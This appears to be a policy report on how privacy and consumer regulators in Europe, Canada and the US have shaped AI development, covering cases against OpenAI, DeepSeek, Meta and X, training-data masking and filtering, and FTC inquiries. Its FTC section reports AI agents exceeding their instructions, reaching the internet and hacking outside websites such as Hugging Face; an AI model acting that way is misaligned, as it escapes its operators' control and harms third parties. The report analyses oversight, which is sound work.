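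Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision. Austria sent its case to Ireland, which confirmed in March 2025 that it was still handling it. noyb tried to keep the Norwegian complaint from going to Ireland too by directing it at OpenAI's American company rather than its Irish subsidiary. Long waits are not unusual. PPC Land reports that an EU court told the Irish authority in January 2025 to investigate a complaint about Meta that noyb had filed in May 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect.

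### Blocking DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free app quickly became one of the most popular in the world. Italy's Garante asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante banned it from processing data about people in Italy. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, and had by then lasted far longer than the four weeks Italians went without ChatGPT.

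OpenAI got its ban lifted by negotiating. DeepSeek had no European office to protect and apparently saw little reason to comply. If a developer doesn't want to return, a ban keeps its product out but gives the regulator no leverage.

In DeepSeek's case it did not fully do even that, because the company had published R1's weights, and anyone in Italy could run the model on their own hardware or through another company's service. This is a reasonable outcome for privacy, since a person who runs the model at home sends no data to China. But it does not prevent misuse, because the Garante's decision does not affect how a downloaded model works, and users can remove its safeguards.

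South Korea's authority obtained a milder and shorter suspension. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and removed its app from local app stores on 15 February 2025, although people who already had the app could keep using it. The authority found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including their prompts, abroad without their consent. The app returned on 28 April with a revised privacy policy. During the ten-week suspension, DeepSeek published an improved version of V3, the model it had used to build R1.

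### Did privacy law delay releases in Europe?

Privacy law has delayed some AI products in Europe, as companies and commentators often say. But the delays are shorter than their complaints suggest, and other laws caused some of them.

Google's Bard is the clearest example. Google opened the chatbot to about 180 countries on 10 May 2023 but left out the EU, where it planned to launch in mid-June. It postponed that launch after the Irish authority said it had not received a proper briefing or an impact assessment. Google launched Bard there on 13 July, with more explanation for users and more control over their data. The authority accounts for about a month of the delay, since Google had already left the EU out of the May release before anyone publicly stopped it.

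Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, was delayed for longer. When Meta paused training on European posts in June 2024, it said it could not launch the chatbot in Europe because, without local data, it would offer people "a second-rate experience". But Meta launched it there in March 2025, two months before resuming that training, so the missing data had not made a launch impossible. Privacy law contributed to the delay, but Meta also had an interest in making the pause look damaging.

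In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September, barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using the image-processing versions, but they could still use the text-only versions. Press reports linked the decision to the GDPR, but no authority had ordered it.

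Privacy law does not explain every late European launch. In June 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to open up to rivals. The features arrived in spring 2025.

Developers have often released their most capable models in Europe without delay. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 in Europe and America at the same time. Delays have more often affected features that raise a new privacy question, such as remembering earlier conversations or acting inside someone's accounts.

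The best documented example of such a feature is ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites, compare flights and make bookings for a user. OpenAI told Ireland's Data Protection Commission about it in February 2025, five months before launch. The Commission reviewed the impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the system behind the product, including its guardrails. According to the Commission, OpenAI then rewrote a help page, added a link to it and put clearer warnings in the app. The agent launched in the United States on 17 July and in the EU before the end of the month, so Europeans waited at most two weeks longer. The Commission does not say whether its review caused the delay.

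On the day of the American launch, OpenAI announced that it was treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology under its safety framework, the first time it had applied that level to a product. The classification meant that OpenAI could not rule out that the agent would help a novice cause serious biological harm. A European regulator had examined the product's guardrails before release, but all the changes it reports concern what users were told.

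Such reviews are now common. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) reviewed about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the process as voluntary and aimed at finding significant risks before products reach the European market. The reviews let a public body see many products early, and its staff can ask for demonstrations. But the staff look for risks to personal data, and a company that expected questions about weapons could presumably decline to discuss them.

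### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it often did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) estimates that Grok generated, and X spread, at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X on 16 February 2026. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's images in this way, built data protection into the feature's design, and carried out the required impact assessment (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The last two duties apply before release, so the inquiry covers whether a developer should have foreseen an obvious misuse and prevented it before launch. This makes it more relevant to safety than most privacy cases.

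A finding against X could encourage developers to test image generators more carefully, but this effect would probably not extend to misuse in general. An impact assessment covers risks to people that arise from the use of personal data, such as a photograph of a schoolgirl, so it would not cover a recipe for nerve gas.

The Irish authority does not appear to have reached a decision by early December 2026. X had already restricted the feature in January, when the authority was one of many in contact with the company and several governments were threatening action. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the images had broken Canadian law and that X's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The European Commission is investigating X separately under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online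 platforms. The EU has also banned AI tools that undress people. Vergnolle notes that this ban took effect in the first week of December, which was apparently before the Irish authority had finished applying the general law.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would make AI training harder to challenge. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, its clause on legitimate interest began as Article 88c of the November 2025 proposal, with a balancing test and an unconditional right to object.

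The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Data with names replaced by codes would no longer count as personal for a company that could not reverse the codes, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains. This would have been the more radical change, because privacy authorities have no power over data that falls outside the GDPR. It would have helped developers more with purchased datasets, such as coded medical records, than with web pages, which are full of names.

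The member states' governments have changed course on the AI clause more than once. In April 2026 they opposed it outright, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September their draft mentioned the idea only in a recital, a passage that explains a law without adding a rule. Industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this would not give businesses enough certainty. On 21 October the governments agreed on a position that put the clause back in the binding text as Article 88bis, but they did not accept the narrower definition.

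Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb's *AI* (2026) states that Germany supported the change on AI. Both could be right, because the German objections Rudl describes are about cookie banners and the lack of an impact study, not AI training.

Schrems calls the agreed text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb reads it as a presumption that anything a company does with personal data "in the context of AI" is lawful, including the use of old chats and posts by people who never dealt with an AI company, and says its safeguards only repeat existing duties. noyb may be too pessimistic, because the clause refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which many developers already rely on. But it is right that the wording matters. Ireland could ask for another pause like Meta's if authorities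 must still weigh each case, but a developer would have much less reason to agree if they must presume that the company's interest prevails.

The changes are still not law, and the European Parliament's political groups held widely differing positions in October 2026, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

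## Did Canada's investigation change how OpenAI trains its models?

OpenAI told Canada's privacy commissioners that it now masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details in text before training its models on it. This changed how OpenAI develops its models more than Italy's suspension of ChatGPT did. But it is unclear how much of the change was due to Canada's investigation, and masking personal details does little to limit what a model learns about weapons.

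### What the commissioners found

The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023, after someone complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. The commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May, and the four offices published their findings on 6 May 2026. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the case began. The offices considered what OpenAI told them about its newer safeguards but did not test any later model.

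The commissioners interviewed OpenAI employees, read long submissions from its lawyers, and tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The commissioners could therefore observe how ChatGPT behaved, but they mostly had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it trained the models.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises the seven issues the regulators examined. Quebec's conclusions varied by issue, so the table lists them separately.

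| Issue | Main finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Quebec's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate purpose | Building a chatbot was a legitimate aim, but OpenAI took too much personal information from the web and licensed sources | Conditionally resolved |
| Consent | OpenAI lacked valid consent to train on this information | Unresolved |
| Openness | OpenAI did not make clear that its training data could include blogs, forums and social media | No finding |
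| Accuracy | OpenAI had not measured how accurate ChatGPT was about people, and its warnings were too weak | No finding |
| Access, correction and deletion | People could not adequately see, correct or remove information about themselves | Conditionally resolved |
| Retention | OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a formal deletion policy | Unresolved |
| Accountability | OpenAI released ChatGPT without dealing with risks it knew about | Conditionally resolved |

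The finding on accountability comes closest to a judgement on safety. The commissioners quoted an OpenAI cofounder who said the company worried about ChatGPT making things up, but released it because other language models were already available and ChatGPT seemed somewhat more factual and safe than those. Comparison with existing models is a weak standard for any serious risk, since each company can justify its release by pointing to the previous one. The commissioners criticised the decision but did not ask OpenAI to change how it decides when a model is ready.

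### Why the four offices disagreed

All four offices concluded that OpenAI had broken the law when it trained the old models. They disagreed about whether its later changes were enough.

Canada's federal law recognises implied consent, meaning that a company can sometimes assume people agree if the information is not sensitive and they could reasonably expect the company to use it. The federal commissioner decided that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models, because masking would remove much of the sensitive information and people now know more about AI training than they did in 2022. The second reason is awkward, since people expect this practice partly because companies trained on their information without asking. The federal office called the whole complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but would fix the problem if it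 kept its promises.

British Columbia's law leaves less room for interpretation. Outside insurance and similar plans, a company can presume consent in two situations:

- The person voluntarily gave the company the information for a purpose that would have been obvious to a reasonable person.
- The company gave the person clear notice and a reasonable chance to refuse, the person did not refuse, and the use is reasonable given how sensitive the information is.

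Someone who described an illness on a forum in 2012 gave the information to the forum, not to OpenAI, and OpenAI never notified them. Masking names in 2025 doesn't change either fact. Alberta's law is similar. Both offices concluded that OpenAI has not obtained, and "cannot obtain," valid consent for scraped data, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026).

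Taken literally, this would rule out training nearly any large language model on web text that includes information about people in these two provinces. But the commissioners declined to rule on models they had not examined. None of them ordered OpenAI to stop training or to delete a model, although the provincial offices, unlike the federal one, can issue binding orders.

Quebec's commission thought that a website's terms could sometimes provide valid consent, if they clearly told people what might happen to their posts. OpenAI could not show that it had checked whether websites' terms did this. The commission also found that OpenAI should not train on ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt in, because Quebec law requires the most private setting by default. By October 2023, a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out, so reversing the default would probably remove most Quebec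 conversations from the training data. But OpenAI disputes that the rule applies, and so far the commission has only recommended the change.

### What OpenAI changed

The next table lists OpenAI's main changes and promises. Those marked "promised" came out of its final negotiations with the commissioners.

| Change | Timing | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mask personal details before training | During the investigation | Development |
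| Test GPT-5 for factual errors, including errors about people | During the investigation | Development |
| Set rules for keeping and archiving training data | During the investigation | Development |
| Retire GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | July 2024 and April 2025 | Product |
| Add web search with links to sources | October 2024 | Product |
| Block individual details about public figures, and use web search to correct errors | During the investigation | Product |
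| Publish a Canadian blog post and a fuller explanation of training data | Promised for May to August 2026 | Product |
| Tell people without an account about training before their first message | Promised by August 2026 | Product |
| Make exports of users' data easier to read | Promised by November 2026 | Product |
| Test a safeguard against revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives | Promised by November 2026 | Possibly a small development change |
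| Send the commissioners quarterly reports | Promised until OpenAI has met its other commitments | Neither: oversight |

The commissioners had originally gone much further, recommending that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and discussion forums. OpenAI did not promise to do this. It still collects and keeps the raw text, but masks personal information in it before training. The federal commissioner accepted this as meeting the intent of the recommendation.

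The new retention rules also let OpenAI keep old training data. When it no longer needs a dataset for training or for repeating experiments, it moves the data to a locked archive that only a small group of employees can open. Conversations have shorter limits. OpenAI told the commissioners that it generally deletes them within 30 days if a user closes their account, and stores those selected for training for up to three years. Retention limits can also affect how a company investigates misuse, an issue that drew attention in Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026.

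The factuality tests count a model's errors in responding to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a short biography. GPT-5's reasoning version had an error rate of 3.7% on biographies without web search and 1.0% with it. On an earlier OpenAI test, designed to provoke false statements about people, the company's models had answered between 15.5% and 70% of questions correctly. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the tests differ and OpenAI did not report a GPT-5 score on the earlier one. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its older model o3 on the factuality tests, which is better evidence of progress.

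### How the masking works

Suppose a forum post reads: "Marie Tremblay, 14 Elm Street, says her doctor doubled her insulin." A tool like OpenAI's would process it in four steps:

1. It detects the words that could identify someone, here the name and the address.
2. It classifies them, using the context to judge whether they refer to a private person, a public figure or a fictional character. For a politician, it might hide the home address but keep the office address.
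3. It masks the private details, leaving something like "NAME, ADDRESS, says her doctor doubled her insulin."
4. The model trains on the masked version. It can learn how people talk about insulin, but not that Marie Tremblay takes it.

OpenAI first used the tool on users' conversations and later extended it to web pages and licensed data. In OpenAI's test on a public benchmark of about 300,000 artificial text samples, the tool found 98–99% of the personal details, with a false positive rate of 3–6%. OpenAI had already fine-tuned the tool on a small part of that benchmark, which probably improved the results. OpenAI also compared the tool's output with human labels on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts. It reported that the tool detected 25% more identifiers than the outside product it had used before, with over 96% fewer false positives.

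This would be a large improvement if it held up on real web pages, which are messier than artificial samples. But if a dataset contained a billion personal details, even a tool that found 98% of them would miss 20 million. Masking also leaves the surrounding text in place, and an unusual story can identify a person even without a name.

### Did the investigation cause the changes?

In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne (2026) attributed OpenAI's improvements to the inquiry. OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it already complied with the law in most respects.

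The retirement of the old models is poor evidence for the commissioner's view. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024, the month it released the cheaper and better GPT-4o mini, and retired GPT-4 almost a year after GPT-4o came out. It would almost certainly have retired both without the investigation. OpenAI's written response to the preliminary findings is dated 2 September 2025, after both models had been retired. The federal office still cited their retirement as one reason it considered the complaint conditionally resolved.

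OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to reduce factual errors and add web search, because customers want correct answers about everything, not just about people.

The case that Canada's investigation led to masking is stronger. OpenAI has less to gain commercially from masking, although no company wants its chatbot to reveal private phone numbers, and it described the tool as recent when it responded to the preliminary findings. But other regulators wanted similar measures: in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board recommended replacing names in training data, and Italy had been pressing OpenAI about training since 2023. OpenAI also used the tool for all the current models behind ChatGPT, not just for a Canadian version, which is better for privacy but leaves no unmasked model elsewhere for comparison. Privacy regulators together probably pushed OpenAI towards masking, but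 how much Canada contributed is unknown.

Canada's influence is much clearer for the smaller changes. In direct negotiations with the commissioners, OpenAI agreed to the Canadian blog post, the earlier notice and the more readable exports. In November 2025, while the investigation was still open, it also fixed a missing opt-out for people who used ChatGPT in a phone browser without an account.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed to the commissioners that the masking tool works as described. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* describes the new safeguards as fact, while Alberta's version of the same text attributes the description to OpenAI. Alberta's wording is more accurate, because OpenAI did not let the commissioners examine its systems. The quarterly reports may not help much, because they cover the promises OpenAI made at the end of the case, which do not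 include the masking tool.

### Why a trained model cannot simply forget

The commissioners also recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models, so that they would no longer use information collected from Canadians without consent, or show why this was impossible. OpenAI replied that untraining is not currently feasible.

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's billions of parameters, or weights. Each adjustment builds on all the earlier ones, so the influence of a single forum post spreads through the model and mixes with that of all the other text. OpenAI keeps no record of which text changed which weight, so it cannot look up the weights that contain Marie Tremblay's address and reset them. The sure way to remove her post's influence would be to train the model again without it, which is very expensive for a large model.

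OpenAI therefore handles deletion requests with the same blocks and filters it uses in Europe. It does this only if it can verify that the details belong solely to the person making the request, which is often impossible for someone with a common name.

OpenAI's explanation is mostly convincing, but its statement that models do not store copies of their training text needs a caveat, because some models have memorised text that researchers could extract. Some methods can also make a model forget approximately, but they often suppress knowledge without fully removing it, and further training can bring it back.

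### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Safety researchers have responded to the same problem by removing dangerous text before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data that included text related to biological threats and some on data without it. They used a keyword list to find suspicious documents and a classifier to decide which to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

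The filtered models knew much less about biological threats but did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The models still substantially resisted this after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training had often failed within a few dozen steps.

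Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). When Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance.

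The method most technically similar to OpenAI's privacy tool is one Rathi and Radford tested in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering damaged the model's other abilities less than dropping documents did. For their largest models, the effect on medical text was like cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000.

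A developer that can scan trillions of words for phone numbers has many of the tools it needs to scan them for virology. Both tasks require running a classifier over the whole dataset with little compute, checking how often it is wrong, and training on the result. But OpenAI did not need Canada's investigation to acquire these tools. According to the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models OpenAI released for download in August 2025, the company reused filters for hazardous content from GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

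Privacy and biosecurity filters remove almost entirely different content. A laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus may contain no personal details except its authors' names, and a model learns just as much from it with the names hidden. A perfect privacy filter could therefore leave a model's knowledge of biological weapons intact. Personal details such as Marie Tremblay's address would likewise pass through a perfect biosecurity filter.

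The Canadian commissioners welcomed web search because it helps users check facts, but it can also make filtering training data for safety less effective. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

Good records of training data would serve both purposes. If testers found dangerous knowledge in a model, its developer could search the archived data for the source and improve the filter before training the next model. OpenAI similarly told the commissioners that it keeps its raw data because it needs to examine how training data affects results and to refine its filters. Deleting the data sooner would reduce the damage from a leak but make this kind of investigation harder.

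## What has the Federal Trade Commission asked of frontier developers?

The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify, whereas the Canadian commissioners had to rely on OpenAI's own account of much of its training. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023, questioned seven companies about chatbots and children in 2025, and demanded records about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Several of its questions were about how developers train and test their models. But none of these inquiries appears to have led to an order, so there is no public sign that the FTC has made a frontier developer build or release a model differently.

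### The 2023 investigation of OpenAI

The *Washington Post* published a leaked copy of the FTC's civil investigative demand to OpenAI in July 2023. The 20-page demand covered the company's conduct since June 2020, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to outside developers. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether its products had harmed consumers, for instance by damaging their reputations.

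| Subject | What the FTC wanted to know | Did it concern development? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where OpenAI got its data, how it vetted the data, and whether it removed personal information | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | How OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to adjust its models | Yes |
| Risk assessment | How OpenAI judged a model's risks and safety before release | Yes |
| False statements about people | What complaints OpenAI had received, and what it did to prevent such statements | Partly |
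| The March 2023 leak | What the bug exposed, whom it affected and how OpenAI responded | No |
| Marketing | How OpenAI advertised its products, and what it knew about users' trust in their accuracy | No |

The FTC's question about risk assessment comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, described outside experts testing whether the model could help with dangerous chemicals or copy itself to other computers. A full answer to the FTC would probably have included records of those tests. But the FTC asked because of false statements and leaked data, and it gave no sign that it would judge whether the tests could detect a dangerous model.

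A company that has to describe its safety procedures to a regulator has a reason to write some down. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, five months after the FTC's demand became public, but there is little evidence that the demand prompted it. Anthropic had published a framework in September without any known demand from the FTC, and both companies had promised the White House in July that they would test their models before release.

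Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the leak of the demand disappointing, but said the company would work with the agency and was confident it followed the law.

The FTC has not announced a complaint, a settlement or the end of its OpenAI investigation, so the outcome is not publicly known. The agency conducts investigations confidentially and can drop one without saying so. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, as well as old orders. The OpenAI investigation was an obvious candidate for review. The FTC may have dropped it then, or may still be using the files from it in the investigation it opened in 2026.

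### The 2025 study of chatbots and children

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information for a general study. Several families had sued chatbot makers over teenagers' suicides, and the agency asked how the companies protected children who treated a chatbot as a friend.

The FTC asked how the companies made money from users' attention and what they told people about data collection, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). It also asked how they tested chatbots for harmful effects before release and monitored them afterwards. These last questions were about development, but they covered only one kind of harm, so a company could answer them fully without mentioning whether its model helps people make weapons.

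Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said it was important to consider chatbots' effects on children while keeping the United States a "global leader" in the industry.

OpenAI and Meta had announced changes earlier that month, before the orders went out. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, switch off features, and be notified if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. OpenAI would also redirect the most distressing conversations to more capable models. These were mostly product changes, and the lawsuits explain them better than a study that had not yet begun. Character.AI, which is not a frontier developer, is a slightly better example of regulators' influence. When it announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, it mentioned press reports and questions from regulators.

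The FTC does not appear to have published a report on the study by early December 2026. Its report on social media and video streaming came out in September 2024, almost four years after it sent the orders. A competition inquiry it opened in January 2024 into investments in AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, led to a staff report after a year. Even a year is long enough for developers to replace the models a report describes.

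### Why the FTC changed its mind about Rytr

Rytr sells a writing assistant that once included a tool for drafting customer reviews. A user could type a few words about a product and get a detailed review describing experiences the user had never mentioned. In September 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with giving its customers the means to deceive people, and with an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and the resulting order barred it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

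Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the case, arguing that the FTC was treating a tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. After he became chairman, the Commission largely adopted this view and set the order aside on 22 December 2025. It had never identified a fake review that a Rytr customer posted, and the tool could also help honest customers put their opinions into words.

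The reversal seems reasonable on its facts. A review generator is a small part of the problem of fake reviews, and a general-purpose chatbot can write them just as easily. The argument for leaving a product alone is stronger for frontier models, because they can help with almost any task and so have far more lawful uses than Rytr's tool did. If the possibility of misuse does not make a product illegal, a developer does not break Section 5 merely by selling a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

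The FTC could still bring a case over misuse if it had evidence of actual or likely harm. This is workable for ordinary fraud, because fraud is common and investigators can find victims. Catastrophic misuse is rare, and the agency would need to act before there were any victims.

The law creates part of this difficulty. Suppose a developer believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its new model will help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, far more than most defective products cause. But because the epidemic is so improbable, it is doubtful that the injury counts as "likely" under the unfairness test. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough. In 2016, however, a federal appeals court refused to read "likely" as covering something with a low likelihood, in a case about the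 medical laboratory LabMD. The ruling was only preliminary, but a developer would cite it.

If a developer's own staff run a model and it attacks somebody's computers, that is an accident rather than misuse by a customer. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Ferguson warned AI companies in September 2026 that the humans who operate "rogue" AI are accountable for it, not the tools. This is consistent with the Rytr decision, in which Ferguson also blamed the person using the tool. During a developer's internal tests, that person works for the developer.

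### The 2026 investigation

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

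The FTC has not explained what prompted the investigation. According to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), an FTC spokesperson said that it had begun in the summer, while a senior official told the *New York Post* that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago". The official also said that it predated the best-known incident, the one involving Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July.

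The demands went out on 14 October, and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported them the next day. Each was more than 50 pages long, compared with 20 in 2023. The FTC asked both companies for:

- documents about security incidents
- documents about their safeguards
- marketing materials
- documents about their privacy policies

The FTC also planned to make top executives testify. These details come from one unnamed person. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the FTC confirmed sending the subpoenas but would not discuss them further.

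The FTC asked about safeguards and about incidents that happened during testing, some involving unreleased models. Consumer law had mostly not been applied to this part of development. Investigators could learn what a model did, when employees noticed, what the company did to contain it, and whether managers ignored a warning. Outsiders otherwise depend on what each company chooses to publish. But the FTC generally keeps material from an investigation confidential, so other developers and safety researchers may learn nothing from it unless a case reaches court.

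The FTC has not said which conduct it considers illegal. It is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which could range from a misleading price to a dangerous product. Its request for marketing materials suggests it is at least considering deception.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" and that safety remained a top priority. Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the reports. By early December 2026, the FTC appeared to have neither sued nor reached a settlement.

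#### The request to METR

Constantin reports that the FTC also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models can carry out long and potentially dangerous tasks on their own. Developers sometimes give METR access to a model before release. Curi's source said in October that demands to third-party AI organisations would come later, but did not name the organisations.

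Reports differ on METR's role. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as one of the subjects of the investigation, but it seems more likely that the FTC wants it as a witness. Section 5 generally does not apply to genuine nonprofits, but the agency can demand documents from almost anyone who has relevant ones. METR's records could show what a developer had learned about a model before releasing it, independently of the developer's own account.

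However, METR depends on developers' cooperation, and no law requires them to give it access. If a company expects everything it shares with an outside tester to reach the FTC, its lawyers may advise it to share less. The agency could reduce this problem by asking METR for a few specific documents instead of everything it has.

#### Has it changed anything yet?

On 28 September, two days before the FTC confirmed its investigation, OpenAI announced that it was halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). This was an important development change because OpenAI held back a finished model over its own test results.

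The FTC probably deserves little credit for this decision. It had not yet sent its demands, and there is no evidence that OpenAI knew of the investigation. The company was also facing lawsuits, press coverage of earlier incidents and pressure from the White House. The prospect of having to defend the release to a regulator may have had some influence, but so may any of these other pressures.

The overlap with the White House will also make later changes hard to attribute. Ferguson co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix the causes. If OpenAI or Anthropic now reports incidents faster, it may be obeying that instruction, preparing for the FTC, or both.

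### Is the FTC stretching consumer law?

Critics were accusing the FTC of using consumer protection to control AI even before the safety investigation became public. They objected to its proposed policy on the accuracy of AI answers, which the agency had opened for comment at the start of July 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the government may not act as the arbiter of truth and urged the FTC to return to its core work of protecting consumers (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026).

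Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. The *Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. To reassure Congress, the FTC adopted the three-part test for unfairness that it still uses today. It did so in 1980, and Congress wrote the test into law in 1994. The agency can therefore no longer ban a practice just because it considers the practice harmful to society.

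The safety investigation does not raise the same free-speech problem, because breaking into a computer does not express an opinion. The objection about the agency's purpose still applies, because Hugging Face is a business and the agents that attacked it were not a product OpenAI had sold. Other laws already cover hacking. Congress has never given the FTC the job of deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release, and judges have become less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. Yet Ferguson has said that AI systems should not be released if they are not safe, which sounds much like a licensing standard.

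One reply is that people can be injured consumers without being customers. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a case against Neovi, which ran a website for creating cheques, and held it responsible for an unfair practice. Fraudsters had used the site to draw money from the bank accounts of people who had never dealt with the company. If an AI agent stole personal data from a website, the people whose data it took would be in a similar position. However, Neovi had kept running its service despite plenty of warning about the fraud. A developer that promptly reported its first incident and fixed the cause would have a much better defence than one that let the same thing happen five times.

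The FTC can act more easily against deception. Companies sell AI models partly on the claim that they are safe, and checking whether sellers tell the truth about their products is among the agency's most traditional work. The FTC needs no new powers to compare a company's advertising with its internal records, but a deception case would punish the false claim rather than the danger itself.

The objection is therefore a weak argument against investigating. An agency does not have to prove a violation before it asks for documents, and it can hardly find out whether consumers were at risk without seeing what happened. The objection would be much stronger against an order that set technical standards for testing or required the FTC's approval before each release.

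The agency's motives are also in doubt. Walker reports that Ferguson has accused AI companies of frightening Americans so that policymakers will build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. In Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, attorneys at the law firm Wiley argue that growing presidential control makes the FTC's enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. This doesn't make the present investigation illegitimate, but a developer may reasonably doubt that the FTC will still focus on the same risks in 2029, so it would be unwise to rely on the agency for safety work that takes years.

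The FTC's other main responsibility, enforcing competition law, could work against safety. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that AI companies have asked for antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to AI development, and that Ferguson has questioned their sincerity. His doubt is reasonable, since competitors who agree to produce less usually do so at their customers' expense. But a developer that wants to spend longer on testing may fear that its rivals will release first, and an agreement could remove that fear. The agency could therefore discourage companies from slowing down together while also punishing them for unsafe releases.

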